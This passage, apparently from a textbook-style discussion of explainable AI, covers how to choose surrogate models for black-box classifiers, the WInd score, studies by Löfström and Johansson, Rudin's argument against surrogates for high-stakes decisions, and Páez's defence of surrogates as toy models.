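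The candidates' ranking also depends on the reader. Someone who works with regression every day may read eight weights faster than eight leaves, and a program may read either almost instantly.

The parts of different surrogates are hard to compare. In *ICE*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2025) give the example of a tree leaf that describes an m-of-n rule and a decision table row that contains a fuzzy rule, whose conditions can be partly true. They know of no established way to compare how readable the two are, so they count each as one item.

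Measuring reading time and correct answers avoids the problem for the questions in the test, but someone still has to judge how many seconds of reading a correct answer is worth and, if there can be only one surrogate, how much weight each question should get. The results may not hold for untested questions. Published comparisons usually count parts, so an analyst can't use them to work out whether, say, a list of nine rules is easier to use than a tree with eight leaves.

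An analyst who can't recruit readers can still do the first four steps, which produce a shortlist but no overall winner. The analyst can then choose by considering which kinds of questions are easy to answer with each family of models, but should describe the choice as a judgement.

### Scores that choose a surrogate

Some researchers have tried to automate the choice. The most recent score of this kind is WInd, which Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge Quality Evaluation with WInd*, introduced in 2025. It combines the share of wrong predictions $p$, the number of rules or leaves $r$, and the share of inputs for which the surrogate gives no output, $c$:

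$$\text{WInd} = e^{-3\varphi p^2} \times e^{-0.01\rho r^2} \times e^{-8\xi c^2}.$$

The user sets the weights $\varphi$, $\rho$ and $\xi$ according to how important each factor is. A perfect score is one.

Sabbatini and Calegari tested WInd on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records. They trained two black boxes and extracted four sets of rules from each, using CART trees and a rule learner called GridEx. None of the eight candidates was best on every measure.

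| Candidate | Accuracy | Rules or leaves | Inputs with an output | WInd with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx, from naive Bayes | 92% | 2 | 94% | 0.92 |
| CART, from nearest neighbours | 92% | 3 | 100% | 0.90 |

With equal weights, the GridEx rules ranked first. When Sabbatini and Calegari gave more weight to accuracy and completeness and less to size, the CART tree ranked first. They intended this, since a user who needs an answer for every patient should prefer the tree.

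Equal weights already imply a strong preference for fewer rules. Going from five rules to six lowers the score as much as increasing the error rate from 5% to about 20%. Few users would knowingly accept that trade-off. They can change the weights or the constants in the formula, but they would first have to notice the problem.

The result also depends on how the rules are written. The CART tree's three rules classify a tumour as benign if its "worst radius" is at most 16.30, as benign if it is at most 16.79, and as malignant otherwise. Removing the first rule changes none of the tree's predictions but raises its score from 0.90 to 0.94, which makes it the winner with equal weights. A program that uses such a score should therefore simplify every candidate first.

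The experiment is also a poor model of choosing a surrogate, because the two leading candidates came from different black boxes. Someone who needs to explain a naive Bayes classifier can't switch to rules extracted from a nearest-neighbour classifier just because those rules score higher. WInd can use fidelity instead of accuracy. A comparison meant for explanation should use fidelity, and all its candidates should come from the same black box.

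*Experimental Study on Generating Multi-modal Explanations of Black-box Classifiers* tests on 15 datasets whether a pool of "gray-box" classifiers, which are easier to interpret, can explain a black box automatically. With a pool, the analyst doesn't have to choose one family of models in advance, but still needs a way to decide which explanation to show when the classifiers disagree.

### Predicting whether extraction will help

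Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, tried to predict from a dataset's properties whether training a black box and extracting a tree from it would be worthwhile. They compared the extracted tree with one grown directly from the data. They used CART to grow both trees, so any difference was due to the labels, and they judged both by task accuracy. Their study is therefore about finding an accurate transparent model and doesn't test how well the trees explain the black boxes.

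The study used 27 datasets, six ways of training the first model (five based on neural networks and one on a single decision tree) and 50 splits of the data into training and test sets. It counted a dataset as suitable if the extracted tree was more accurate in over half of the comparisons. It then described each dataset by properties such as its number of records and classes, and trained a decision tree on 26 datasets to predict whether the remaining one was suitable.

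They did this with the original features and with features recoded as yes/no values, using either all the first models or only the best one in each round. This table shows how many of the 27 datasets they predicted correctly, compared with always guessing "unsuitable".

| Features and models | Always "unsuitable" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, best model | 17 | 19 |
| Recoded, best model | 16 | 20 |
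| Original, all models | 21 | 19 |
| Recoded, all models | 20 | 25 |

The method predicted 25 out of 27 correctly, but it did worse than the constant guess when it used the original features. Löfström and Johansson also used a different minimum node size for each of the four predictions. If they chose these sizes after seeing the results, the scores are too high.

According to the tree for the best case, extraction is more likely to help when there are many records per class but few records per feature. With only 27 datasets, this finding can suggest what to try but can't replace the comparison.

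The middle column is more informative, showing that extraction helped on only 6 to 11 of the 27 datasets. This count is somewhat unfair to extraction because ties counted against it, and ties are common on small datasets such as one with 57 records.

### Answering the questions without a surrogate

In the invented example, the analyst had to find the right answers before marking the readers' answers. For the auditor's question, this took 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 queries and counted how many decisions each feature affects. The analyst can give the auditor these counts, which are more reliable than any reader's answer. A surrogate is only worth adding if the auditor also wants to know how each feature affects the decisions.

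The loan officer can also do without a surrogate if changing one feature is enough. With 20 features and ten alternative values for each, a program needs 200 queries to try every one-feature change for an applicant, which takes just over three minutes at one query a second. But there are 190 pairs of features with 100 combinations each, so trying every two-feature change takes 19,000 queries, or more than five hours. A surrogate can help here by narrowing these to a few promising combinations for the program to check.

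Direct queries are less useful for the auditor's other question, whether a higher income ever counts against somebody. A single case proves that it does, but if the program finds none, there may still be one among the applicants it didn't try. A surrogate can suggest which applicants to try, but it can't settle the question either.

An organisation that controls its own classifier can also replace part of it. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models, in which a transparent component handles some inputs and passes the rest to a black box. The bank might use a fixed rule to refuse everyone with debt of 40% or more, and use the black box only for the others. The rule is then the real reason for those refusals, so there is no fidelity to measure. Vidal and Ferry call the share of inputs that the transparent component handles "transparency", and some training methods balance it against accuracy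 and size. But the inputs left to the black box are probably the difficult ones, and people are likely to have questions about those.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should go further and avoid black boxes altogether for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes an argument against surrogates that runs roughly as follows:

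1. If a surrogate agreed with the black box on every input, it would compute the same thing and nobody would need the black box.
2. So a surrogate for a black box that people do need must disagree with it somewhere.
3. Where the two disagree, the surrogate's explanation is wrong. A surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time.
4. Users can't know for certain whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones.
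5. Therefore they can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box.

The first premise is right for global surrogates that people can read. Some exact surrogates are too large to read, but the bank could still use one to make its decisions. However, an analyst who can only query the black box can rarely establish that a surrogate agrees with it perfectly. As Renftle and colleagues point out, one email is enough to show that two spam filters differ, but showing that they are the same is almost impossible if either is a black box.

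The second premise is false for local surrogates. A surrogate can match the black box perfectly for applicants similar to borrower B and be useless for others, so the bank would still need the black box.

The fourth premise is too strong about the surrogate's outputs, but not about its reasons. If the loan officer can query the black box, one query is enough to check whether the surrogate agrees with it about a particular applicant. If they disagree, the explanation is certainly wrong and the officer can set it aside. But the surrogate can also match the black box's output for a different reason, which the officer can't detect by comparing outputs.

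Rudin considers this a more important problem than disagreement, and illustrates it with COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so the linear model may have used race to make up for the non-linearity it couldn't represent. In that case, COMPAS might not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. So even when a surrogate agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, the share of its explanations that are right could be much lower.

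A poor surrogate is a reason to distrust its explanations, but not the black box itself. A bank can have years of repayment records showing that its classifier predicts well, however poor the surrogate is. But the bank still lacks a reliable account of how the classifier makes its decisions, which it needs if it has to justify them or find errors that the records don't reveal.

Rudin also raises objections that apply even to a perfectly faithful surrogate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. Explaining the black box does not prevent these mistakes, whereas using a model with only three factors would result in far fewer.

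### How often a transparent model is good enough

Giving up the black box is attractive only if a transparent model predicts about as well. Rudin says it usually does when the features are meaningful, and that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates to COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

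A benchmark on 90 public two-class datasets gives a more systematic comparison. For each dataset, the researchers trained black boxes (neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and some very large transparent models) and three kinds of transparent model with at most seven parts. They also fitted small surrogates to the outputs of the best black box. They scored all the models against the true labels, mainly by F1.

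The best black box beat the best small transparent model on 62 of the 90 datasets. The difference was small on most datasets but very large on a few. On the other 28, the transparent model did at least as well, sometimes much better. So black boxes are more accurate on average, but an organisation that never tries a transparent model will sometimes use an opaque one that is no more accurate.

The benchmark may overstate the advantage of black boxes. Its trees and rules were built with greedy methods, not the optimal ones Rudin recommends, and were held to a strict limit of seven parts. The datasets were also fixed, so nobody could use a readable model to find and correct errors in the data, as the New York team did. But the benchmark may also understate the advantage, because its black boxes did not include boosted trees, which are often the most accurate method for this kind of data.

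Surrogates were slightly more accurate on average than transparent models trained directly on the data (p = 0.003). The improvement came from datasets where the black box was best, and the researchers suggest that the black box filters out some of the noise in the labels. But they used the test results to choose the best surrogate from five methods and the best directly trained model from three, so the surrogates had more chances to score well by luck.

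This result also conflicts with Löfström and Johansson's, where extraction helped on a minority of datasets, and with Eshbaugh's on insurance data, where a linear model trained on the true values beat the surrogate. Anyone who wants to replace the black box should therefore still fit both a surrogate and a model trained on the true values.

Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. A stricter version would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. Rudin acknowledges that building such a model can take a lot of expertise and computing time, but considers this a smaller burden than the consequences of a flawed model when the stakes are high.

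### When the black box belongs to someone else

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose which model to use. A refused applicant, an outside auditor or a small lender that rents its classifier can't follow it. They need to know what the existing black box does, and they can't learn that from a transparent model that predicts repayment equally well. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of people correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different people.

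Similarly, the three rules that match COMPAS's error rates are a good reason for a court to stop paying for COMPAS, but a defendant who has already received a high score can't use them to find out why. Past decisions still need an explanation even if the organisation replaces its black box.

Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to understand from models that are secret, and puts COMPAS in the second group. Its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. A surrogate is a poor substitute for publication, but it may be all that outsiders can get, and they can build one only if they obtain enough of the model's outputs. Rudin sees policy as the only way around companies' interest in secrecy.

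### Surrogates as toy models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez defends simple surrogates, even though they are partly wrong, by comparing them to the toy models that scientists use to understand complex phenomena. Boyle's law, for example, rests on the false assumption that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide, but people still learn something about gases from it.

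Páez discusses the limits of this comparison at length. A toy model in physics describes the world, whereas a surrogate describes another model. Researchers remove some scientific simplifications as their computers and mathematics improve, but removing all the simplifications from a surrogate would only bring back the black box. Other scientific simplifications keep the factors that cause a phenomenon and leave out the rest. We can't claim that a surrogate does this, because several equally accurate surrogates may use different features.

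Páez concludes that a surrogate's value depends not only on how closely it resembles the black box but also on what people can do with it, such as using the black box successfully and correctly working out what would happen if an input were different. A surrogate must approximate the black box reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. How much detail it needs depends on who is using it and why.

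This is a good answer to the claim that a surrogate with some errors is worthless. But it sets a demanding test, because people have to draw correct conclusions about the black box, not just the surrogate. The wine tree of Bin Rawshan and colleagues would only partly pass, because it helped people predict the network's output much more than it helped them change it.

Páez's main example is Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. He argues that patients benefit most from it, because it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking can change their classification from high to low risk. But patients want to avoid diabetes, and changing their classification doesn't necessarily achieve that. The tree also links fungal nail infections to low risk, which doesn't mean that catching one would help prevent diabetes. Páez acknowledges that surrogates don't provide causal knowledge by themselves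 and describes them as a first step towards it.

Rudin and Páez agree that surrogates don't describe the black box's inner workings. Rudin also objects to calling them "explanations" and would prefer a name such as "summaries of predictions". They mainly disagree about whether such a summary is good enough to justify keeping a black box when the stakes are high, and Páez's "reasonable degree" of approximation doesn't settle that question.
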